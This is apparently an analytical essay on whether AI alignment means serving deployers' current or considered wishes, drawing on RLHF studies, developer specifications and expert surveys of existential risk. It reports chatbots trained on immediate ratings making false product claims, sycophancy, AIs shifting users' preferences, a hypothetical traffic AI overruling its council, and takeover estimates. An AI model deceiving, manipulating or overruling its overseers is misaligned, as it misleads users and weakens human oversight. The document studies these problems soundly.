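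For harder questions, the draft suggests an "honest oracle", a process that reliably answers truthfully to the best of its knowledge. Before letting a system go ahead with a cure for cancer, people could ask the oracle whether doing so would lead to anything they would immediately regret if they knew about it, or what ten copies of themselves would conclude after debating it. Carlsmith doubts that anyone's considered values are well defined, so he thinks the answers to many such questions are about all there is to know about those values. People would then have to decide which answers to act on. He acknowledges that an honest oracle could be dangerous or extremely difficult to build.

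On the night of the vote, a councillor could have asked an honest oracle, "Will we regret these fences?", and heard about the shops and the older residents. The council would then have made its own decision, and nobody would have had to build a system that cares about the council's considered wishes. But the oracle only helps people who ask, and the councillors had no particular reason to. Carlsmith's proposal therefore has the same weakness as Shah's, because it relies on deployers who want to think carefully.

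By Carlsmith's standard the fences are not an alignment failure, because the system did not seek power beyond what people intended it to have. Even if people voluntarily handed the running of civilisation to AIs and bitterly regretted it, he would not call this a loss of control as long as the AIs never went rogue. He agrees that it could be bad, but thinks writers on alignment have been too interested in preventing this kind of badness. The system that builds crossings against the council's orders has gone rogue despite its good judgement, though on far too small a scale to count as a loss of control. He accepts that the future might sometimes go better by human standards if an AI went rogue, for instance because its values were better than those of the dictator it served. The mix-up at the two junctions is an ordinary error, and a case that serves neither kind of wish matters to his definition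 only if it involves power-seeking or prevents people from getting the main benefits.

Carlsmith still needs some account of what users and designers intended. He considers a written specification that happens to imply that an AI should lie about its safety when a terrorist questions it, although its writers never thought about terrorists. It may be impossible to say what they intended in that case. If the specification happened to imply that the AI should kill everyone, they clearly would not have intended that. For his purposes, it is often enough to prevent behaviour that people would have strongly rejected "after only a bit of reflection". This is close to the rough rule for telling current wishes from reflective ones, under which the council did want the fences.

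He accepts that some unclear cases could have very high, perhaps existential, stakes. For those, people would have to decide beforehand what behaviour they want, or build AIs that can reflect on the question as they would have. He also hopes that superintelligent AI will help people make wise decisions, which is one of the benefits he cares about most. But his definition requires only that people have *access* to this help. A government could solve the alignment problem in his sense and still order something irreversible and far worse than the fences, without ever asking its AI whether it would regret the plan.

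## Evidence of the gap in AI systems in use

To measure how often deployers' current wishes differ from their considered ones, researchers would have to follow many organisations for years and work out what each would have wanted with fuller knowledge. Most of the available evidence only compares users' immediate ratings of an AI's work with what they say or do once they know more. This evidence is about users rather than deployers, but it still matters because developers train AI systems partly on immediate ratings.

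### How training rewards immediate approval

A company building an AI assistant starts with a language model trained on a large body of text. It then asks people to judge the model's answers, often by picking the better of two. It uses these judgements to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answers people would pick, and adjusts the assistant until the preference model scores its answers highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that developers now also train on synthetic data based on written specifications, but that human feedback remains central and most of it captures short-term preferences.

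Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, and they respond to more than its quality. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites research in which people preferred answers that agreed with them and overestimated the accuracy of assertive ones. Models trained to imitate human judges also favoured longer answers. Drawing on psychology and behavioural economics, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) explains that quick judgements rely on obvious cues such as fluency, while later ones can take account of consequences and of what else the person might have done.

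### Rating a purchase twice

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings change once people see the consequences. They built a simulated shop in which a chatbot knows the features of every product and the shopper has to ask about them. A purchase scores −1 if the product lacks something the shopper requires. Otherwise, its score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays £1,000 when the cheapest suitable product costs £800 scores 0.8. Buying nothing scores 0.

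Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot says so, the shopper leaves with a score of 0. If it falsely claims that one model has 8K, the shopper buys it and scores −1, but ends the conversation pleased. An immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects, and the chatbot's claims shape that expectation, so training on such ratings rewards false promises as well as good advice. Liang and colleagues instead show the rater a simulated outcome before asking for the rating. Because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, a false claim no longer raises the rating.

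The researchers trained the small language model Llama-3-8B both ways, using another language model in place of human raters. They then recruited 200 people online and assigned 100 to each version, across ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

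| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer with only the immediate ratings could hardly have told the two chatbots apart, and would have slightly preferred the worse one.

This is strong evidence that approval can mislead, but it is not really an example of "obeyed but regretted". The shopper wanted 8K both before and after the purchase, so a chatbot that sells them a television without it also fails by the standard of current wishes. The study could not have detected a change in values, because the experimenters set the participants' shopping requirements. The case would resemble the fences if the chatbot described the television truthfully and sold the shopper exactly what they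 asked for, and the shopper later decided that a television that size had spoiled the living room.

### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues' study comes closer to examining people's own values. They looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude models that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to make value judgements that were not really their own or act against their values. They could rarely observe a user's values directly, so they mostly measured the *potential* for these effects. For example, a conversation has the potential to distort a user's actions if the user hands most of a personal decision to the AI.

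A Claude model classified 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, and the other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. Users may like being told what to do, and some might still like it after reflection.

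In some conversations, however, users regretted sending AI-drafted messages to partners, former partners or relatives, and returned to say things like "it wasn't me". The classifier found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 18,000 such cases daily. Sharma and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the AI.

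Conversations with this kind of regret received *fewer* thumbs-up than average, as one would expect if users rated them after things had gone wrong. So although the study shows that risky conversations are popular and that some end in regret, it does not show whether any users gave a thumbs-up and later changed their minds. The ratings also apply to whole conversations and come only from users who chose to give them.

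Some users who adopted false beliefs ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. Their conversations received more thumbs-up than average. A researcher who counted only regrets would class these conversations as successes, but many of the users would presumably have wanted something else if they had known the truth.

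Training may not fully transfer users' preference for disempowering answers to the model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to select among them. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The preference model's scores thus favoured such answers less than the users' ratings might suggest, but did not reliably count against them.

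### Flattery and political tweets

Sycophancy, where an AI flatters or agrees with people at the expense of accuracy, can win their approval while changing their views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment on how people respond to such an AI, as part of research on conflicts between people. On the study's rating scales, sycophancy raised how highly people rated the answers' quality by 0.38 and their willingness to use the AI again by 0.51. It also raised their belief that they were in the right by 1.08 and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 0.53.

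These people might never regret the conversation. Someone who is now surer of being right, and so doesn't apologise to a friend, may remember the AI's advice as good. The experiment did not test what people would have thought after hearing the friend's side, but it suggests that waiting for a user's later opinion is not enough if the AI helped form it.

Social media offers an older comparison, between what people click on and what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's algorithm for ranking posts by expected engagement. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses the audit's data, the researchers collected two feeds for the same users, one ranked for engagement and one in reverse chronological order. The engagement feed contained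 more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

Clicks and survey answers are both evidence of what someone wants now, so both sides of this comparison belong to the current reading. People can say they dislike angry posts without much reflection. When Milli and colleagues explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences, they found less anger and partisan hostility, but possibly more content that reinforced users' existing views. Users might regret that on reflection too. The audit also illustrates the difference between users and deployers, since an algorithm that keeps people clicking may be doing what the company that deployed it intended.

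### From users' regrets to deployers' considered wishes

Regret is imperfect evidence of what someone would have wanted after reflection, partly because good decisions can turn out badly. Suppose an AI helps many people write sincere apologies, each with an 80% chance of being accepted. If everyone whose apology is refused regrets sending it, about 20% of users will have regrets, even if all of them would still have sent the apology after a month's thought about the odds. Those who were refused might not have sent it if they had known the reply in advance. Whether their regret counts against the AI therefore depends on whether the idealisation procedure gives people knowledge of the outcome or only of the odds.

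It is also uncertain how much these findings apply to deployers. A council or company often has committees, lawyers and time to deliberate, so its approval may be better informed than a shopper's. But the shopper finds out about the missing 8K within minutes, while the council needed years to see what the fences had done, and longer delays make it harder to learn from mistakes. The studies support the general claim that immediate approval is unreliable, but they do not measure how often deployers would reject their long-term plans after reflection.

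### A model of raters with mistaken beliefs

If a rater misunderstands what an AI has done, one solution is to interpret the rating in light of the misunderstanding. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. A system that accounted for this mistake could infer that the raters valued grasping the ball.

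Lang and Forré define a human belief model with four parts: the features a person cares about, how strongly each feature is really present in what the AI did, how strongly the person believes it is present, and which sets of values the person might hold. If R is the value the person places on a feature, then:

- true value = the sum, over all features, of (actual strength × R)
- feedback = the sum, over all features, of (believed strength × R).

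The task is to infer the true value from the feedback. Lang and Forré call whatever the feedback leaves undetermined the "ambiguity", and they call the model "complete" when there is no ambiguity.

Their example is about computer code; the numbers here are invented. A reviewer values working code at +3 and a security flaw at −5. She sees a working program, misses its security flaw, and scores it +3, although its true value to her is −2. A system that treated her score as the program's true value would learn to produce more programs like it. A system with the right model of her beliefs would attribute the +3 to the code working, but it still couldn't tell from her feedback whether she likes or dislikes security flaws.

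Next, she reviews another working program, notices its flaw, and gives it a value of −2. Since working code is worth 3 to her, the system can infer that a flaw is worth −5. It can then correct the first program's value to −2, even though she never found the flaw in it.

This approach corrects the reviewer's beliefs about what the AI did but keeps her values fixed. It is a small step towards the reflective reading, and would cover the case of the shopper with the television but not the head of transport's choice between lives and open streets. The method also depends on knowing what people believe. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify this exactly, and suggest approximating it with large AI models.

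### A model of preferences that an AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of fixed values in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each step. They add a set of "cognitive states" a person could be in. Each cognitive state covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function. The AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single way of acting is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

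In their example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first dislikes the theories and scores each showing at −100. But one showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each at +100. Suppose for simplicity that doing nothing always scores 0, and that the AI shows him conspiracy theories twice:

| Whose judgement counts | First showing | Second showing | Total |
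|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +200 |

If Bob's judgement at each step counts, the AI has no net gain or loss after two showings and a net gain from the third onward. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to recommender systems that learn from clicks over time. They compare judging by Bob's final state to standard RLHF, because raters judge an answer after it may already have influenced them.

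The AI should not always defer to the original Bob either. If he had already believed conspiracy theories when the AI learned his preferences, serving that version of him would mean leading him back to the theories whenever he began to doubt them.

The reflective reading would add another judge, Bob as he would be after reflection. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a "privileged reward" proposal, because it gives one reward function authority over the rest. They object that somebody has to choose that function, and that serving it can move the person's actual preferences away from it. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

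The researchers compared eight possible rules and found that each either encourages influence that people might not want or can be too cautious to be useful. One rule they proposed, for instance, lets the AI act only if every version of the person considers the result at least as good as doing nothing. Under this rule, the AI does nothing in Bob's case.

Training on later endorsement would therefore be risky, since a traffic system could earn the council's approval in year ten by getting people used to the fences. Liang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by making the simulated outcomes independent of the chatbot's claims. That protects the shopper's knowledge of the facts, but it would not stop an AI from changing what the shopper cares about.

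### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies also publish documents that set out how their models should treat a user's wishes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and plays a large part in Claude's training. Joe Carlsmith, the critic of idealised values, is one of its two lead authors. According to Villpress' *Anthropic Revamps Claude's AI Constitution to Address Potential Consciousness*, the constitution treats genuine helpfulness as a balance between what users want and their long-term wellbeing.

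Concern for wellbeing takes Claude beyond people's current wishes, but wellbeing is not the same as what they would want after reflection. A climber might know all the risks of K2, think about them for a year, and still want to go. An AI serving her considered wish would help plan the expedition, while one concerned for her wellbeing might try to talk her out of it. Wellbeing and considered wishes agree more often about habits like checking one's phone at two in the morning.

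Villpress also reports that safety, which includes not undermining human oversight of AI, takes priority if Claude's values conflict. Like a rule of stopping on command, this favours current wishes. The constitution combines concern for a user's future with deference to what its overseers want now, and these don't contradict each other because they involve different people's wishes. If Anthropic currently wants Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing, Claude follows the company's current wishes by sometimes considering more than what a user wants at that moment.

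OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI does not train its models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if it did, OpenAI "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This policy keeps the models close to what people ask for, and so to the current reading. But OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. Benefit is a higher standard than approval, as the example of the shopper with the wrong television shows, and someone has to decide what it requires when users ask for things that may harm them.

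The regretted messages are a good test of both approaches. Suppose a user asks for a break-up text that is ready to send. An AI that follows the request would write it, while one concerned about the user's wellbeing might hesitate. Sharma and colleagues warn that even a well-meaning AI can disempower users by replacing their value judgements with its own, and they suggest that assistants check in with people from time to time. The AI could ask what the user most wants the other person to understand. A user who has already thought about it can answer in a sentence and get the text, and the question gives anyone else a reason to think before sending it.

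## How the reading changes estimates of alignment failure

Estimates of permanent losses on the scale of humanity's whole future rest on expert judgement, because researchers cannot count such losses as they can count how often users regret a message that an AI wrote for them. An expert who answers Bensinger's second question has to forecast what AI systems will do and decide what "intended" means. The answer is a single number, so readers can't tell how much of it is due to the forecast and how much to the decision.

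### The answers in 2021

Bensinger sent his survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed it on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The survey ran from 3 to 26 May 2021, and about 38% of the recipients replied.

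Bensinger first asked about losses from too little technical safety research. Respondents were to compare the real future with one in which humanity made a huge research effort, such as ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built human-level AI. He also asked a second question, about deployers' intentions, because some people might expect misalignment even after such an effort, and they would give a higher answer to the second question than to the first.

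| | Too little safety research | AI not doing what its deployers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Lowest answer | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Highest answer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

One respondent gave ranges instead of single figures. Of the other 43, 29 gave a higher answer to the second question, nine gave the same answer to both, and five gave a lower one.

These numbers come from a small group surveyed in 2021, and Bensinger warned against drawing strong conclusions from them. People with some views may have been more likely to reply, and respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and took the risk very seriously. The results also surprised him. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the one in his first question, but only 11 of the 19 such respondents did.

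The answers also varied widely between organisations. On the second question, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 0.8, while the six from OpenAI averaged about 0.2.

### What the respondents' comments change

Three respondents gave an alternative answer to the second question in case Bensinger meant something different by it. A fourth described an unusual kind of failure they had included, but didn't say what their answer would be without it.

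| Answer given | Alternative answer | What the alternative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.38 | Takes "what the people deploying them wanted/intended" literally |
| 0.96 | 0.85 | Does not count deaths caused by careless deployers as unintended |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | Leaves out cases where AI merely lacks the ability to do what people want |
| 0.50 | None | Would leave out failures that result from incoherent human preferences |

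The respondent who answered 0.56 had taken the question to be about AI systems doing things that are systematically bad for the future. They pointed out that its literal meaning is different, because deployers may want things that would make the future worse, and it could then be better if their AI systems did something else. Their answer to the literal question was about 0.38.

Of the alternatives, this comes closest to the difference between the two readings, because it separates bad results from results that went against the deployers' intentions. But the 18 points probably include cases like that of the mayor who rigs an election, who could get what he intended on both readings. The respondent also didn't specify whether the literal figure was based on deployers' current wishes or their considered ones.

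The respondent who answered 0.96 thought there was a large chance that deployers would not care much what their systems did. They still counted the resulting deaths as unintended, since even a careless deployer tacitly expects something other than instant death. Without those cases, the answer might be 0.85. The difference depends on whether an unstated expectation is part of an intention. It is under the rough rule for telling current wishes from reflective ones, because deployers would object at once on hearing that their system was about to kill them. The higher figure therefore fits both readings.

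The estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.15 when it leaves out failures caused by limited ability. This respondent thought that humanity might need very advanced AI to reach a nearly ideal future. If nobody ever builds it, weaker systems will fail to bring about what people want, but it would be odd to call them misaligned. The respondent called such cases "somewhat vacuous" and gave 15% as the answer on the most plausible narrow reading. This distinction resembles Christiano's separation of motives from competence, and it applies equally to current and considered wishes.

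The fourth respondent counted as lost those futures in which human preferences are so incoherent and path-dependent that robust success was never possible. An AI could then only shape people's preferences into something arbitrary and satisfy those, and people would dislike the result if they had reflected along a slightly different path. The head of transport had the same problem with the two arguments, but here it affects a whole civilisation. The respondent doubted that such cases were central examples of a lost future.

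The respondent answered only 0.15 to the first question. Incoherent preferences could explain some of the gap, since more safety research cannot find a robust solution if none exists. But the respondent did not break down the 0.50, so the comment doesn't show how much of the gap they explain.

The second question was ambiguous in other ways. A respondent who answered 0.8 was unsure which worlds to compare. Another, who answered 0.2, thought "drastically less" could describe either a disaster or a wonderful future that could have been even better, and tried to give an answer between the two. The MIRI researcher who asked about current values and values after reflection gave no alternative figure, so the one comment that raised the distinction directly cannot be used to measure its effect on the estimates.

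### Why the survey cannot measure the effect

If we substitute the three lower figures, the answers fall by 0.18, 0.11 and 0.35, a total of 0.64. With 43 people answering, that lowers the mean by about 0.015, from 0.40 to just under 0.39. The median stays at 0.3.

The mean changes little because only three of the 43 answers changed, so the small shift doesn't show that interpretation hardly matters. Most of the other 40 respondents didn't say how they had read the phrase. Together, the three answers that changed fell by about 32%. If all 43 fell by the same proportion, the mean would drop to 0.27.

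There is no good reason to expect that either. People probably commented on the wording because it affected their answers, and Bensinger noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities left far more substantive comments than the rest. Also, none of the three was switching between current and considered wishes. The survey is compatible with that switch making almost no difference to the average or a very large one.

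### One forecast, two answers

An invented forecast shows how large the difference could be. The four cases from the traffic example can also describe humanity's future if the deployers are whoever puts the most powerful AI systems to work. Suppose a forecaster gives each case the probability below. Suppose also that a future is drastically worse than it could have been whenever it fails to serve what the deployers would want after reflection. That assumption judges the future by the deployers' considered values, and a different standard could change the total.

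| Case | Probability | Drastic loss | Loss blamed on AI, current reading | Loss blamed on AI, reflective reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both served | 0.56 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Obeyed but regretted | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Neither served | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Overruled but endorsed | 0.01 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

The forecaster should answer 0.19 to Bensinger's second question on the current reading and 0.43 on the reflective one. The chance of a drastic loss is 0.43 either way. The answers differ by 0.24, the probability of "obeyed but regretted", which counts as the deployers' own mistake on the current reading. The AI also fails on the current reading when it overrules its deployers, but this causes no loss in the example, so it doesn't change the answer.

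Under these assumptions, the gap between the two answers equals the probability of "obeyed but regretted". Someone who thinks deployers will almost never regret an irreversible decision can ignore the ambiguity. For everyone else, the ambiguity makes answers hard to compare. For example, two researchers might both answer 0.3. One uses the current reading and also expects a 0.2 chance of drastic losses that deployers ask for, which brings the total to 0.5. The other uses the reflective reading, so their 0.3 already includes such losses, which makes them much less pessimistic than the first.

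How the AI obtains its deployers' approval can also change the estimates. Suppose that in 0.06 of the 0.24, the AI wins approval by methods the deployers would have objected to immediately if someone had described them. The AI has then violated a current wish about how it may influence them, so the estimate on the current reading rises to 0.25, while the reflective estimate and the total both remain at 0.43. A forecaster who uses the current reading therefore has to decide what counts as manipulation.

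The choice matters for judging safety work as well. Suppose a new training method makes AI systems much better at following current wishes, and cuts the probability that neither kind of wish is served from 0.19 to 0.05. Some of the newly obedient systems will follow instructions that their deployers would regret. If they do so as often as the systems that were already obedient, 30% of the 0.14 will go to "obeyed but regretted" and the rest to "both served". Compare this with a programme that gives deployers better advice and halves the chance of "obeyed but regretted", with all of the reduction going to "both served":

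| | Chance of drastic loss | Answer on the current reading | Answer on the reflective reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| AI follows current wishes better | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Deployers get better advice | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

On the current reading, the training method removes about three-quarters of the risk from misaligned AI, and the advice removes none of it. Yet the advice reduces the overall chance of drastic loss slightly more than the training method does. A funder who looked only at the risk from misaligned AI on the current reading would choose the training method and might think the problem nearly solved, even though a one-in-three chance of drastic loss would remain.

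### A broader question with lower answers

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021) reported a similar survey in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The mean estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 0.23, and the median was 0.1.

Their definition included any such catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. It explicitly included cases where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. It therefore covered "obeyed but regretted" on either reading, along with wars and deliberate misuse. Anyone answering both surveys consistently should have given this question a probability at least as high as the one they gave Bensinger's second question, but the mean was 17 points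 lower and the median 20 points lower.

The definitions can't explain a difference in that direction. Part of it may come from who replied. Five of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. But without the MIRI staff and those who gave no affiliation, the mean answer to Bensinger's second question is still 0.28 and the median 0.26. The format may have contributed too. Bensinger asked for a probability, whereas the earlier survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. Differences like these could easily hide an effect of the reading or be mistaken for one.

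Carlier and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused a catastrophe and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have led to it. In one of the five named scenarios, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people actually care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. A small example would be a traffic system that keeps reducing annual deaths while the city's streets empty. The mean probability for each named scenario was between 15% and 18%. Multiplying by the overall mean of 0.23 gives about 0.04, but this is a rough guide because people with high overall estimates may have divided them among the scenarios differently.

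That is much less than the 0.24 in the invented forecast, but the scenario is also narrower than "obeyed but regretted" because it leaves out deployers who ask for something hard to measure and later wish they hadn't. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

*Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* describes about ten "walkthroughs" that the survey's organisers used to improve the questions before launch. A reader still complained that one question combined the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little. The organisers defended the combination but agreed that they should have made it clear in the instructions.

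### Christiano's separate figures

In 2023 Christiano avoided some of this confusion by publishing several probabilities side by side. He gave 22% to an AI takeover and 46% to humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out how the larger figure breaks down:

- 22% for AI takeover
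- 9% for additional extinction risk, for example from more destructive wars or terrorism
- 15% for messing up in some other way during a period of rapid technological change, such as "driving ourselves crazy", creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

Unwise commitments fit "obeyed but regretted" well. AI systems could carry them out exactly as their deployers wish, and people could later be unable to undo them. A permanent dystopia fits less well, because a dictator who deploys AI to create one might be content with it even after reflection.

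Takeover only roughly matches failure on the current reading, since an AI can go against its deployers' wishes without taking over. Still, more than half of Christiano's 46% falls outside takeover, which suggests the gap between the readings could be large for someone with his views. He cautioned that these were rough guesses that changed from day to day, and that most had little to do with his own work.

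The reaction to Christiano's post shows how easily people confuse a total with one of its parts. One reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%. The same reader asked what to call the 46%, because "AI risk" seemed wrong for a risk that, in Christiano's view, mostly didn't come "from AI".

Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). That warning corresponds most closely to his takeover estimate, and we can't tell from it whether he has also changed his mind about the other 24 points.

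### Newer surveys

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts, which has run them since 2016. In its main question about catastrophe, AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

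This question doesn't mention deployers or what they intended, so a respondent doesn't have to choose a reading of "intended" before counting a catastrophe that deployers asked for. But the answer cannot show how much of the risk comes from AI systems acting against anyone's wishes. The question also covers fewer outcomes than Bensinger's, since people might survive and stay in charge but still build a future worth far less than they could have had.

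AI Impacts has tested how wording affects answers to a related question. In its 2023 survey, each participant received one of three versions of a question about the same outcome: a general version, one limited to the next 100 years, or one about catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%, depending on the version.

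Comparisons between different surveys are harder to interpret. Before the discussion at a public event at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the general question, and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the change in wording among the likely reasons for such a high figure, along with the self-selected audience, the use of ranges instead of exact answers, and more than two years of progress in AI. The results cannot show how much each contributed.

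Some critics think asking for probabilities is the wrong approach altogether. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that such surveys hide the uncertainty and diversity of researchers' views. They analysed 4,260 responses to their own survey, which asked what one thing about AI worried people most. Only about 3% of researchers named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation or jobs.

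O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that respondents will interpret even the most carefully designed question differently. Open questions don't remove that problem, because the researchers then have to interpret the answers. One of their categories, "alignment and control", covers worries about whether AI "aligns with human values/control". That wording could refer to the values people have now or to those they would have after reflection.

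AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a different criticism, that people who were less worried about extinction may have dropped out of the survey. It calculates that the 2023 medians would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least concerned. This eases the worry about who answered, but doesn't show how they interpreted the question.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and also had each model choose the most likely primary cause from four categories. The median estimate of the risk was 10%, and almost all the models chose loss of control over AI. The models have probably learned from text about the earlier surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Because each model chose only the most likely cause, the results also don't show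 how the 10% divides among the four categories.

None of these newer surveys asks about deployers' intentions, so none of them specifies a reading. A survey could measure the effect of the reading by giving half its respondents a question about what deployers want at the time and the other half a question about what deployers would want after reflection. If answers were as spread out as they were in 2021, about 270 people would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the halves, by the usual statistical standard. With only 44 people, the difference would have to be about 25 points for the same chance of detection. AI Impacts' latest round, with 1,580 respondents, would have been large enough. A smaller survey could instead ask each person for the probability of a drastic loss in each of the four cases, which would be enough to calculate that person's answer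 on either reading.

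## How the reading changes estimates of the value of the future

The invented forecast judged the future by the deployers' considered values, but respondents to Bensinger's survey had to choose their own standard. They could use the deployers' current values, the deployers' values after reflection, humanity's values after reflection, or a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

These standards can rank the same futures differently. Suppose a coalition of governments runs the most powerful AI systems and must decide what to do with the rest of the galaxy. Today it wants a prosperous Earth and would leave the other stars alone. After reflection, it would want its own citizens' descendants to settle them. Humanity as a whole would want all peoples to share in the settlement, also after reflection. Suppose too that, independent of all these wishes, it is morally true that more happy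 lives are better no matter whose they are, and that both settlements would contain the same number of equally happy people.

| Yardstick | Stars left alone | Coalition settles the galaxy | All peoples share the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's current values | Best | Second | Worst |
| Coalition's considered values | Worst | Best | Second |
| Humanity's considered values | Second | Worst | Best |
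| Independent standard | Worst | Joint best | Joint best |

If the AI systems leave the stars alone, as the coalition asked, the result is the best of the three futures by the coalition's current values and the worst by the values it would hold after reflection.

Moral realists believe that an independent standard exists, meaning that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Antirealists deny this. In *Introducing Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) suggests that one can usually translate between the two positions by replacing the realist's "correct moral view" with "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". The "I" here is the person making the judgement, who need not be a deployer. An antirealist answering Bensinger might therefore have used a fifth yardstick, his or her own considered values, which could differ for each of the 44 respondents.

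### The four cases by two yardsticks

To show how much the choice between current and considered values matters, we can give each of the four cases a value between 0 and 1, where 0 is worth nothing to the deployers and 1 is the best future they could have had. By their considered values, "obeyed but regretted" is worth 0.1, and "overruled but endorsed" is worth 0.9 rather than 1 because they might still mind how the result came about. By their current values, getting what they asked for is worth 1 whether or not they would regret it, and being overruled is worth 0.2.

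| Case | Probability | Value by considered values | Value by current values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both served | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Obeyed but regretted | 0.24 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Neither served | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Overruled but endorsed | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected value | | 0.593 | 0.802 |

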